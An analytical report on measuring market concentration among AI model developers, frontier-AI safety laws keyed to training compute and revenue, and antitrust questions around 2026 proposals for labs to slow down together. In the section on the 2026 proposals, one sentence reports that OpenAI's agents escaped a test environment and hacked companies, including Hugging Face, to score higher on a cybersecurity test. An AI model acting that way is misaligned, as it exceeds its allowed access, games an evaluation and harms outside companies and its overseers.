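Menlo Ventures has also invested in Anthropic. The page carrying its report had a banner congratulating Anthropic on its share sale, signed "From your partners".

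Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a rival investor that owns part of OpenAI, runs its own survey. a16z's *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race* put OpenAI's share of spending at about 56%, around the time Menlo put it at 27%. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI but Anthropic is gaining fast*, a16z polled 100 executives at companies with revenue of at least $500 million.

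Menlo's survey ranked Anthropic first and a16z's ranked OpenAI first, and each firm had invested in the company its survey ranked first. That is a good reason for suspicion, but the surveys also measured different things. Menlo's shares cover only APIs, while a16z asked very large companies about their spending on models in general. Anthropic's revenue has since passed OpenAI's by most counts, and OpenAI gets a far larger share of its revenue from consumers. Menlo's ranking is therefore probably right for 2026, though its exact shares are less certain.

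Trends in market share are harder to read than rankings. Menlo Ventures' *Mid-Year LLM Report 2025* (2025) put Anthropic's share at 32%, but according to a footnote this was a share of usage, not spending. A trend line from 32% to 40% to 55% therefore combines two different measures.

Later writers can add errors when they reuse survey figures. *An Eye on OpenAI* (Rolfes, 2026), an analyst note from the data company PitchBook, includes a chart that presents Menlo Ventures' 40%, 27% and 21% as figures for early 2026, with a small note that the "2026 data is interpolated". The chart also dates OpenAI's 50% share to about 18 months earlier, but Menlo had dated it to the end of 2023.

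A survey can also count businesses instead of dollars. Marshall (2026), in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*, reported data from the news site VentureBeat on 162 businesses' main platforms for running AI agents. OpenAI's was the main platform for 33% of them, Google's for 24% and Anthropic's for 11%. Of the 75 businesses that used OpenAI's platform at all, 52 made it their main one, compared with 17 of the 45 that used Anthropic's. These figures are compatible with Menlo's result, because a business can coordinate its agents with one company's tools and spend more on another's models.

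### Card payments and website visits

Card records show what customers paid, so they do not depend on anyone's memory. Ramp, which provides corporate cards and expense software, publishes data on its customers' AI purchases. In August, Kitson (2026) explained in *OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market* that analysts relied on such data because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was listed or disclosed its finances. Ramp's data cover only its own customers. If one of them buys Claude through Amazon's cloud, the payment goes to Amazon and may not look like an AI purchase.

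The evidence on consumers is much better. *Competition in Generative AI* (Egan, Russel and colleagues, 2026) analyzed card payments by 174 million US consumers. In April 2026, 2.9% of them paid for a product from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI. About 2.4% paid OpenAI and 0.5% paid Anthropic, a ratio of almost five to one. In the same year, Menlo found Anthropic well ahead among businesses.

The study leaves out free users and business customers. It cites estimates that consumers provided about 60% of OpenAI's revenue in early 2026 but about 20% of Anthropic's, so its data cover a much larger share of OpenAI's sales. Two of the four authors are on the advisory council of Fiserv, a payments company, and one of them is also a paid consultant.

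Website visits include free users, and the CMA used them to establish that it could review Microsoft's hiring of Inflection's staff. Rolfes reports that ChatGPT's share of AI web traffic fell from 86.7% to 64.5% in a year. The square of ChatGPT's share alone adds 7,517 points to the concentration index before the fall and 4,160 after it, so this market remained very concentrated. ChatGPT's weekly users still rose from 400 million to 920 million in the year to February 2026, but rivals' traffic grew faster. Visits leave out phone apps and use through other software, as they did in the Inflection case.

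### Tokens and downloads

OpenRouter charges customers about 5% to route their requests and publishes rankings of models by tokens used. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) note in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* that customers get a 1% discount if they let OpenRouter include their traffic in the rankings. The rankings leave out customers who buy directly from a model developer or a large cloud provider.

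In 2025, open models, which anyone can download and run, consistently had less than 30% of OpenRouter's tokens. In a 2026 snapshot, the venture capitalist Tomasz Tunguz found that they had 69.1%. Their share rose even faster on a similar service run by the software company Vercel. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* reports that it went from about 11% in April 2026 to 62% on August 22, but cautions that this is only one service.

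Their share of spending is far lower. In Menlo's survey, open models had 19% of businesses' tokens and 4% of their spending on models. Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* cites nearly identical figures from the software organization Mozilla, which found 20% of tokens and 4% of revenue. Price explains the gap. According to 岳, open models cost an average of $0.13 per million tokens and closed ones about $0.70, so the open models' share of spending should be:

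(0.19 × 0.13) ÷ (0.19 × 0.13 + 0.81 × 0.70) ≈ 4%

At the same prices, even the 69.1% of tokens on OpenRouter would be only about 29% of spending. Token counts help show which models developers are trying, but they greatly overstate the sales of cheap ones. They also inflate the shares of models that write at length. Agents now use about 80% of OpenRouter's tokens, and one agent left running overnight can use more than many people.

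For open models, researchers also count downloads from Hugging Face. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) covers 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models and shows that Google, Meta and OpenAI lost much of their combined share to independent developers and, in 2025, to Chinese companies. In *The ATOM Report*, Lambert and Brand (2026) combined downloads with usage and with counts of models that others built from each original, and found that Chinese open models overtook American ones in the summer of 2025. Downloads don't measure use directly, because a company can serve millions of people after downloading a model once, and some daily downloads may come from automated tests that have no users.

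| Measure | Leader | Who is missing | Who produced or paid for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business spending on APIs (Menlo Ventures) | Anthropic, 55% | Consumers, buyers outside the US | An investor in Anthropic |
| Large companies' spending on models (a16z) | OpenAI, about 56% | Smaller companies, consumers | An investor in OpenAI |
| Main platform for agents (Marshall) | OpenAI, 33% | Differences in how much each business spends | A news site |
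| Paying consumers (Egan and colleagues) | OpenAI, about 83% of those who pay | Free users, businesses | University researchers with card data |
| AI web traffic (Rolfes) | ChatGPT, 64.5% | Apps, APIs | An investment data company |
| OpenRouter tokens, July 2026 (Akimitsu) | Largest provider, 19% | Customers who buy elsewhere | The routing service |

### An index that fell from 4,558 to 2,086

Some researchers have used proxies to calculate an HHI. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026), a study mainly of falling token prices, calculates one for paid access to language models. The index fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to 3,215 in early 2024, 2,290 in early 2025 and 2,086 in early 2026. OpenAI's share fell from 65% to 34%, while DeepSeek's rose from zero to 13% within 18 months.

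Du describes the market as moderately concentrated since 2025, using the 2010 threshold of 2,500. By the current threshold of 1,800, it was highly concentrated on every date. Most of the fall came early, with the index dropping 1,343 points in the first year and 204 in the last. If it kept falling by 204 points a year, it would reach 1,800 in mid-2027.

It is unclear how Du estimated the market shares. The study used prices for 318 models collected from OpenRouter on one day in March 2026, Epoch AI's database of notable models, and 62 historical prices. None of these sources shows how much any company sold. Du acknowledges that without transaction volumes the study needed "proxy-based market share estimation", but does not name the proxy. The published figures are consistent with one another, since squaring OpenAI's 65% share gives 4,225 of the 4,558 points, but readers cannot reconstruct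 the other firms' shares from the paper.

The proxy was probably not business spending, because 岳's figures from Menlo give DeepSeek 15% of the 4% that goes to open models, or less than 1% of the total. It was probably not OpenRouter's token count either, because Demirer and colleagues found that Anthropic, Google and xAI each led that service at some point in 2025, and every company had less than a fifth of its usage by July 2026.

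The general trend is believable up to 2025, because OpenAI's early lead also shrank in Menlo's data, but the individual values deserve little weight. Du concludes that the market is correcting itself and that antitrust action is therefore less urgent, but Menlo's spending figures show concentration rising sharply since 2025.

### An index of 360 from counting relationships

*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) counts publicly reported relationships between companies, such as investments, supply deals and partnerships. The team started with 36 model developers and searched Google for news of their deals in each month from November 2022 to October 2026. A language model extracted the relationships from more than 13,000 documents. The team checked 50 of the extracted relationships by hand and confirmed 45. It could not check four, for reasons such as missing pages,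 and one was established but had been recorded as only proposed.

The network contains 1,204 companies with relationships that concern AI models. Each company's share is its fraction of those relationships, with repeated reports in the same month counted once. The resulting HHI is 0.036 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 360 on the usual scale. That is as concentrated as a market with about 28 equal-sized companies, while Du's HHI of 2,086 corresponds to about five.

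Much of the sixfold difference probably arises because a normal HHI includes only sellers, while a network also includes the companies that buy from them. If one company sold models to 100 customers and had no rivals, the normal HHI would be 10,000. In a network, each of the 100 relationships has two ends, so the seller accounts for half of the 200 ends. Its 50% share contributes 2,500 points, and the customers add just 25 in total.

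The paper's description implies that it counts both ends this way. If so, and if the buyers are all small, the method cuts the HHI to about a quarter of its value. Du's 2,086 would become roughly 520 even if every seller's share stayed the same.

The remaining gap has several plausible causes. Each relationship counts once, whether it is worth $10 billion or nothing, so a large deal raises a company's share no more than a small one. The data also pool almost four years, which averages out changes in who leads. Many of the companies in the network are cloud providers, investors and software firms that do not compete to sell models. Cen and colleagues warn that weighting companies by revenue would probably show more concentration.

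An HHI of 360 therefore does not mean that the market for models is fragmented. If all 1,204 companies had equal shares, the index would be about 8, so relationships are heavily concentrated among a few of them. The HHI is more useful for comparing parts of the dataset than as an absolute level. Relationships involving chips and computing power have an HHI of 540, which fits the OECD's view that competition is weaker there.

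The trend in concentration is less clear than Cen and colleagues suggest. They conclude that concentration in the whole network is rising, because the busiest tenth of companies has a growing share of relationships. But they also report that the number of equal companies implied by the HHI is rising, which means that the HHI is falling. Both can happen when many small companies join a network in which the largest are also making more deals. The searches were in English, so the data probably omit many relationships among Chinese developers, whose models had about 66% of OpenRouter's usage in July 2026, according to Akimitsu.

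### The argument that competition is strong

On November 12, 2026, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, published *Generative AI*, a study it had commissioned from the consultancy RBB Economics. The study found the evidence consistent with effective competition and favored vigilance over broad regulation before any harm occurs.

*New CCIA Study Finds Generative AI Market Remains Dynamic and Competitive* (Jones, 2026) reports that the lead on a popular coding leaderboard changed hands 13 times in 22 months, and that 28 firms released more than 90 models in 2025. It also reports that the price of performance equal to GPT-4's fell by 98% in about three years. On one large gateway for developers, it found that the combined share of the three largest US AI developers dropped from about 72% to 29% in the year to June 2026.

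The gateway figure is the weakest of these because it measures share of usage, and cheap open models were taking over such services at the time. Over a similar period, Menlo estimated that the combined share of businesses' spending on deploying AI going to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google rose from 50% to 69%. Both estimates can be correct, but a company with a growing share of spending is not obviously losing market power because it processes a smaller share of the text.

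Falling prices mostly help customers who are happy with last year's quality. Du found that prices of the cheapest models halved about every 13 months, while flagship prices did not fall steadily. Demirer and colleagues found that the average price customers paid per token stayed fairly constant because many switched to better models.

### How readily customers switch

CCIA also argues that customers shop around, since 78% of companies use at least two model families and 59% use three or more. But in records of actual use, Demirer and colleagues found that more than half of firms used a single model in any given month. The share using several doubled from about 25% to 50% between mid-2023 and mid-2025, but most of those firms still put over 90% of their usage into one model. The researchers think these firms were mainly experimenting.

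Some of this difference comes from the data. The researchers took their firm-level records from Microsoft's Azure cloud, which did not offer Anthropic's models during the period, so a company that also bought Claude elsewhere could look loyal to one supplier. Two of the four authors work at Microsoft and one is affiliated with Amazon.

The same study found that a new version of Anthropic's Sonnet model took customers mainly from older versions of Sonnet. The top model in a ranking can therefore change while customers stay with the same supplier.

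Consumers switch providers much more than businesses do. Egan and colleagues found that only 20% to 45% of subscribers were still paying the same provider a year later, a lower rate than for many other subscriptions, and that switching rose around major model releases. Rolfes reports somewhat higher retention for OpenAI, where 59% of subscribers stayed for a year, compared with 88% of business customers. Turnover among ChatGPT subscribers is therefore a poor guide to whether a bank that has built its software around one model will switch.

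CCIA treats the use of several services at once as a sign of competition, because a customer who already has two suppliers can easily drop one. Egan and colleagues found that this had become less common among consumers. They treat the decline as a sign of competition too, because subscribers had less reason to pay for a second service as the services grew more alike. Their reading is more convincing for consumers because, unlike a count of suppliers, their statistical model separates people who like AI in general from people for whom two services are worth more together than separately.

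### What to measure when leaders keep changing

Most economists would not treat any of these shares as conclusive, because they care about market power, which is a firm's ability to raise prices or let quality slip without losing too many customers. In *The Evolving Concept of Market Power in the Digital Economy*, a background note for the OECD, Mancini (2022) treats market shares as preliminary indicators and argues that market power should remain a core guiding principle. Akimitsu cites the economist Carl Shapiro's point that concentration can rise because efficient firms win customers, so an authority has to find out why it rose.

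Market power is hard to observe directly because measuring it requires knowing firms' costs. Du tries to infer it from prices. OpenAI charged $15 per million input tokens for its reasoning model o1, and in early 2025 DeepSeek offered a comparable model, R1, for $0.55. Du concludes that OpenAI's high price reflected market power, not cost. That assumes DeepSeek covered its costs and that customers saw the models as equivalent, and Du shows neither. The example is better evidence that a rival can undercut a high price within months.

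Egan and colleagues reach a similar view from customers' behavior. In their model, consumers respond strongly to price and care little which provider they use, so providers have little room to charge more. They say this would change if rivals could not match one provider's quality. Their results would then no longer give reason to expect low prices, and the usual signs of a healthy market, such as many firms and many releases, might not reveal the problem quickly.

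In *Measuring Dynamic Competition in Digital Markets*, Aoki (2026), who is affiliated with the Japan Fair Trade Commission, proposes tracking indicators in six areas together instead of relying on one index. The areas are market power, entry and growth of new firms, innovation, changes in market position, switching, and access to strategic inputs. Their weights would vary between technologies and over time.

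Frontier AI would score well on innovation, and on entry if new models count as entry. It would score badly on access to inputs, because five companies owned an estimated 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. It would also score well on switching by consumers, but its score on switching by businesses would be doubtful. The overall verdict would depend on how the indicators are weighted, so a regulator and a company could reach different verdicts from the same dashboard. But they would have to argue openly about which indicator matters most, which they would not have to do with a single HHI.

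The indicators would also show that a market can be both changeable and concentrated. Anthropic overtook OpenAI among business customers by mid-2025, as the dynamic view would predict, and spending in Menlo's figures then became much more concentrated within a year. Whether that concentration matters depends on whether another company can overtake Anthropic.

Thomas argues that when nobody can measure shares properly, market definition, shares and market power merge into one analysis of how competition works. The most useful missing data would come from asking businesses what they would do if their model supplier raised its prices by 5%. The hypothetical monopolist test depends on that answer, but the surveys by Menlo, a16z and VentureBeat mostly report which suppliers companies already use.

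## Safety laws that apply by training compute and revenue

A competition authority can weigh several imperfect indicators together, but a safety law needs a threshold that determines which companies must comply. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union all base that threshold on training compute, and the three states add a revenue test. Companies know their own compute and revenue, while outsiders mostly have to estimate them.

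### The size tests in the four laws

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), this total includes operations used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material changes. A company that has trained or started to train such a model is a frontier developer. It is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates together had gross revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Affiliates are companies that control it, that it controls, or that share its controlling owner.

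The New York State Senate's text of the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) contain the same two tests in almost the same words.

Every frontier developer must publish basic facts about a new model, report serious safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Those above the revenue threshold must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, summarize their risk assessments when they release a model, and send the state regular summaries of any assessment of risks from internal use.

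The EU AI Act has a lower compute threshold and no revenue test. Article 51 presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. The law firm Davis Polk (2025) noted that California's threshold is ten times higher. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used in frontier training runs grows four- to fivefold a year, so a tenfold gap equals about a year and a half of growth.

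| Law | Training operations | Revenue, with affiliates | What the company files | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ | Above $500 million | Incident reports and risk summaries, but no registration | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | More than 10²⁶ | Above $500 million | The same, plus a registration statement every two years | Starts January 1, 2027 |
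| Illinois SB 315 | More than 10²⁶ | Above $500 million | The same, plus a registration statement every year | Starts January 1, 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ | No test | Notice to the Commission within two weeks of crossing the line | Duties since August 2025; Commission enforcement from August 2026 under the Act's original timetable |

### Who can check a company's size

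Under California's SB 53, each company determines for itself whether it exceeds the training compute and revenue thresholds, and the law does not require it to disclose either figure. The public learns that a company considers itself a large frontier developer when it publishes a safety framework. A company that wrongly concludes it is below a threshold publishes no framework for outsiders to challenge.

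New York comes closer to a check by requiring large frontier developers to register with an office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which will publish a list of those that have filed. The registration statement must give the company's names, addresses, contacts and main owners. It doesn't have to include compute or revenue, although the office can ask for more information. Rivals, journalists and former employees could at least point out a name missing from the list.

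New York and Illinois also divide their administrative expenses among the registered companies. A company that fails to register when required owes its share plus $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is small for a business with $500 million in revenue.

New York is still building its enforcement staff. *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) reported the office's first full-time hire in September. *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported in November that registration was open and that the attorney general had set up a separate enforcement unit.

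Illinois will require independent audits from 2028, and auditors will be able to see unredacted documents. But only large frontier developers have to hire an auditor, so the audits will not find a company that wrongly believes it is too small to qualify. An employee might expose such a company, and Illinois protects staff who work on critical safety risks if they report that their company has violated the law.

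The European Commission has the strongest powers. Developers must keep technical documentation that includes the compute used for training, and the Commission can demand that documentation and access to the model. The Commission does not have to publish the figures.

### Whether $500 million means gross sales

All three state laws use the phrase "annual gross revenues" without defining it. "Gross" usually means before subtracting expenses, which does not settle how to count a sale made through a partner.

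Suppose a developer sells $600 million of model access through cloud providers and keeps a fifth. If gross revenue means everything customers paid, the developer has $600 million and must meet the heavier duties. If it means the revenue in the company's accounts, two developers with these same sales could have different legal obligations, because one that reports partner sales net would record $120 million and avoid the heavier duties, while one that reports them gross would not.

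Direct sales reduce the gap between the two readings but don't eliminate it. For example, a developer with $300 million in direct sales and $600 million in sales through partners would have $900 million in revenue on one reading and $420 million on the other.

The ambiguity makes no difference to OpenAI or Anthropic, whose revenues are far above the threshold. It could matter for other companies devoted to developing models, none of which had reached $1 billion in annual revenue when You and Bye counted. New York's office could settle the question for that state, since it can adopt rules to implement the Act.

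It can also be unclear which affiliates' revenue counts. Alphabet's revenue clearly counts for Google's AI lab. A large investor's revenue counts only if the investor controls the developer, and the laws do not define control. The CMA's inquiries into Microsoft and Google showed that control can be hard to judge.

### Hard cases

A laboratory that had raised billions of dollars and trained a model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations without selling anything would be a frontier developer in all three states, but not a large one. It would therefore not have to explain how it manages catastrophic risk. In New York and Illinois, the penalties for missing documents and unreported incidents apply only to large frontier developers, so those states would have little means of enforcing the laboratory's lighter duties.

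New York's original Act covered developers that had spent more than $5 million on compute for one frontier model and more than $100 million in total, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). In March 2026, the state switched to a test based on revenue. The change made the law match California's, but it also exempted well-funded developers with no customers.

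The revenue test is also slow to cover a fast-growing company, because it uses revenue from the previous calendar year. If a startup's annualized revenue rises steadily from zero in January to $900 million in December, it earns $450 million that year. It would then be exempt for all of the following year, even if it earned several billion dollars.

A second difficulty is distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a stronger one. The smaller model can come close to the stronger one's ability with far less compute. Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) shows that New York's original Act covered smaller models derived from large ones, but the amended version dropped that clause, and the California and Illinois laws have no such clause.

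How much this matters depends on who trained the teacher model. A company that trained both models is already a frontier developer, but it could release the student without the report that a frontier model requires. A company that trained only the student, on outputs bought through an ordinary account, could fall outside the law. The preamble to the EU Act counts the compute used to generate synthetic training data, which would include the compute used to produce the teacher's outputs but not the compute used to train the teacher.

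On paper, the state laws count compute used for further training after the original run. A model that took 7 × 10²⁵ operations at first would reach 9 × 10²⁵ after one round of reinforcement learning that used 2 × 10²⁵, and 11 × 10²⁵ after a second. The second round would make it a frontier model, though customers might see only a new version number. The laws do not count the compute a model uses while answering, so a developer can make its model more capable by letting it reason for longer without adding to the total.

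The rule is harder to apply when one company modifies another's model. *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them* (Curl, 2025) considers what happens if Airbnb fine-tunes Alibaba's open model Qwen for customer service. SB 53 seems to count the compute used to train the original model, and Out of Control's *More on SB 53* notes that the revenue test covers a company's whole revenue, not just its AI revenue. Airbnb could then be a large frontier developer, but neither Airbnb nor the state could be sure because Alibaba has not disclosed Qwen's training compute.

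If the compute used to train the original model does not count toward a modified model's total, companies could put near-frontier models into products with little oversight. Illinois legislators saw this problem, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), filed in May, would have treated a person who modifies someone else's frontier model as a frontier developer only if they met the definition with respect to the modified version. The enacted law left that clause out.

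The state laws cover internal models, which market shares leave out, because the legal definition depends on training rather than release. Large developers must describe how they manage the risks of using these models and send the state summaries of their assessments every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The summaries are exempt from public records laws, and a company owes a public report only when it makes a model available to others. The EU Act covers internal models less fully, because its duties apply mainly to models that companies place on the European market and its preamble exempts some purely internal uses.

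### Estimating the training compute of closed models

Outsiders have two main ways to estimate how much compute a training run used. One starts from the model. The original run takes roughly six operations per parameter (the adjustable numbers inside the model) for every token of training text. IBM's Granite 3.0 8B has about 8 billion parameters and learned from about 12 trillion tokens, so the estimate is:

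6 × 8 billion × 12 trillion ≈ 5.8 × 10²³

IBM reported 5.66 × 10²³, so the method works well when a developer discloses both numbers. Developers of closed models usually disclose neither, and no simple formula of this kind covers reinforcement learning.

The other way is to multiply the hours the chips ran by the speed they achieved. IBM's 832,102 H100 hours imply about 190 trillion operations a second per chip, roughly a tenth of the H100's rated 8-bit speed. At that rate, a run of 10²⁶ operations needs about 147 million chip-hours.

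Meta reported using 7.38 million H100 hours to train Llama 4. At IBM's rate, that is about 5 × 10²⁴ operations, and even at the chip's full rated speed it is 5.3 × 10²⁵, about half the American threshold. The disclosure is therefore enough to place Llama 4 below the American threshold, but not to determine whether it exceeds the EU's, because the range runs from below that threshold to well above it.

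Company-wide estimates leave little reason to doubt that the five developers Epoch AI studied can train models above the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, though they don't prove that any particular model crossed it. Epoch estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025. If all of that hardware ran at IBM's rate, it could perform 10²⁶ operations in about three and a half days. SpaceXAI, the smallest of the five, would need about ten days.

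A developer with 20,000 H100s would need about ten months to reach the compute threshold at IBM's rate, or five if it used its chips twice as efficiently. An outsider who does not know how long the run lasted cannot tell whether the model crossed the threshold. Developers of this size also have the most reason to stop just short of it.

Training compute has become harder to estimate for individual closed models since early 2025, which means SB 53 took effect while the public evidence for applying it was shrinking. Epoch AI noted in May 2026 that data on closed frontier models were limited after early 2025. Some of the more open developers have also stopped reporting it. Wan and colleagues record that AI21 Labs, for example, reported 6.00 × 10²³ operations in 2024 and gave no figure in 2025.

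### The repealed federal reporting duty

The US government once planned to collect these numbers itself. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, told the Commerce Department to require reports from AI companies under the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the government demand information from industry. Companies training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to report their current and planned training, how they protected the finished model from theft, and the results of safety tests. The threshold was 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

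Companies would also have to report large computing clusters, their locations and their computing power. A cluster counted if its machines, connected by fast networking in one data center, could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations a second. About 50,000 H100s reach that rate at their rated 8-bit speed, and would perform 10²⁶ operations in under 12 days if they sustained it.

The White House said in January 2024 that it had begun requiring reports from developers. That September, the Commerce Department proposed a permanent rule with quarterly reporting. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, before the department finalized the rule.

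The training-compute threshold in the federal order remains in use in state law, although the order itself has ended. The law firm McDermott observes in *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* that the Illinois threshold mirrors the federal one, and California and New York use it too. But the states did not adopt the federal reporting duty. None of their laws requires a company to state its training compute, and none covers computing clusters.

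The federal plan would have handled some of the hard cases better. It had no revenue test, so it would have covered a laboratory with no customers. It also applied to planned training, so officials would have learned of a model before it existed. They could also have compared developers' claims with reports on the computing clusters where models are trained. The public would probably have seen little of this, because the reports would have contained trade secrets. A company could also have avoided the cluster reports by training a model across several smaller sites.

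### The case for a simple first filter

A large advantage of simple thresholds is that a developer can apply them before training, when it knows its compute budget but not what the model will be able to do. They also cost little to apply and spare most of the industry. According to SB 53's preamble, the aim is to track the most advanced systems while "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier".

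The legal think tank LawAI, commenting on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), supported thresholds but warned that fixed numbers are particularly likely to become obsolete. It said they may cover large models that turn out to be manageable and miss smaller ones that better algorithms or distillation make dangerous.

The capability that a compute threshold corresponds to can change quickly. According to Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, algorithmic efficiency has often doubled every 16 months. If that pace held, a developer in December 2026 could use about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to match the ability of a model trained with 10²⁶ operations in October 2023. The newer model would be above the EU's threshold but below the American ones.

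California's procedure for updating its definitions is weak because its Department of Technology can only recommend changes. By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, the department must recommend whether to change them. California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* lists what it must consider, including how early a developer can tell whether it falls under the law and whether anyone other than the developer can verify this. The second criterion addresses the main weakness of the current test. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee records that, while the bill was in progress, legislators removed the attorney general's power to adjust the definition and raised the revenue test from $100 million to $500 million.

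Several alternatives would change what the law measures:

- Capability tests look at what a model can do, such as whether it can help someone make a weapon. They come closest to the risk itself, but they are possible only once a model exists, and someone has to choose, run and pay for them. LawAI recommends using compute as an initial filter and capability evaluations as a complement.
- Spending tests, like New York's original one, catch a rich developer with no sales. But spending is at least as hard to see from outside as revenue, and falling chip prices would mean that a fixed dollar amount buys more compute each year.
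- A test of the company's business would limit the law to firms with substantial AI development. Curl suggests combining this with a cumulative count of compute, which would leave out Airbnb but include Google and Microsoft. Officials would then have to decide what "substantial" means.

Another option is to count all the compute a company uses for AI development instead of the compute used for one model. Outsiders can estimate company totals much better, because data centers are visible and suppliers publish accounts. A developer could not avoid such a test by distilling a model, splitting up its training or keeping its best model private. The estimates have wide ranges, but this doesn't matter if the whole range is above the threshold. The lowest figure in any of Epoch's intervals for the five developers was 551,000 H100-equivalents, so a threshold of 100,000 would have included all five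 at the end of 2025.

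## Antitrust and proposals for labs to slow down together

A developer that takes more care than safety law requires may fall behind its rivals. In 2026 leaders of several frontier developers, often called labs, proposed slowing down together to avoid this. But antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they sell, so officials have to decide whether to treat an agreement made for safety differently.

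### The proposals of 2026

In June Anthropic called for a way to coordinate a worldwide pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In July OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked at least two companies, including Hugging Face, to score higher on a cybersecurity test. About a week later, staff and senior executives of the leading labs asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

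Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, followed with a three-step plan on September 12. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes that each lab give outside evaluators the access an employee has, that labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, and that governments then negotiate with authoritarian states. Amodei acknowledged that some of this coordination would be "legally challenging". The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly supported the idea the same day.

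On November 30 OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. Labs would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could rise as safety methods improved. The proposal did not specify where the first limit would be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules, as Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. In *People must remain in control of the future*, the education writer Downes (2026) called the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is harsh, but a lab could endorse the proposal as written without changing its plans.

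OpenAI suggested measuring progress by perplexity, which indicates how well a model predicts text. If a model gives probability pᵢ to the piece of text that actually comes next, then over N pieces:

loss = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N), and perplexity = e^loss

A model that always gives the right continuation a probability of 50% has a perplexity of 2, and one that gives it 25% has a perplexity of 4. Lower perplexity is better. Labs measure it after the first stage of training, before they use reinforcement learning to train the model to solve problems and carry out tasks.

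Anthropic's chief science officer replied on December 4 with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but gave three reasons not to rely on loss to set a limit. Loss doesn't capture what models gain from reinforcement learning. Labs can shift the figure by changing how they set up training or format the test. And a cap on loss would push labs toward more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous.

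A lower loss does not always mean a more capable model. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but o1 scored 142.5 on a capability index and GPT-4o scored 127. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points less. Each lab also measures loss on its own code, so outsiders can compare how quickly two labs' figures improve but cannot tell from them which lab is ahead.

Capping perplexity might still slow progress. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated that open reasoning models with the same perplexity improved 52% as fast as the best open models overall (range 35% to 75%). If closed models behave the same way, a cap would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov was unsure that they do, especially once a cap gave labs more reason to improve models in other ways.

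### What the law and the agencies say

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, weighing benefits to competition against harms. They condemn a few kinds, including some agreements to limit output, without considering the justification. An article in Lawfare warns that a detailed pause agreement might fall into that group, because it would set when competitors may bring products to market.

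A safety motive may not protect an agreement to slow down from antitrust liability. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended their ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids led to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this argument, holding that the rule of reason does not allow the defense that competition itself is unreasonable.

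Section 1 does not stop a company from slowing down by itself. Kaplan describes OpenAI's idea as one that labs could adopt individually, each promising not to cross common limits. A lab is acting alone if it keeps its promise whatever its rivals do, but it looks much more like a party to an agreement if it keeps the promise only while they keep theirs.

Four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on September 18, basing their case almost entirely on public statements (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). Amodei had written that certain safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one, and the next day its policy chief said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs treat this sequence as proof that the companies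 knew the legal risk. They accept that a company may decide on its own to slow down for safety (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

The statements are good evidence that the labs were talking, but weaker evidence that they had agreed on a particular limit. In late November, OpenAI was still proposing limits without saying where it would set the first one.

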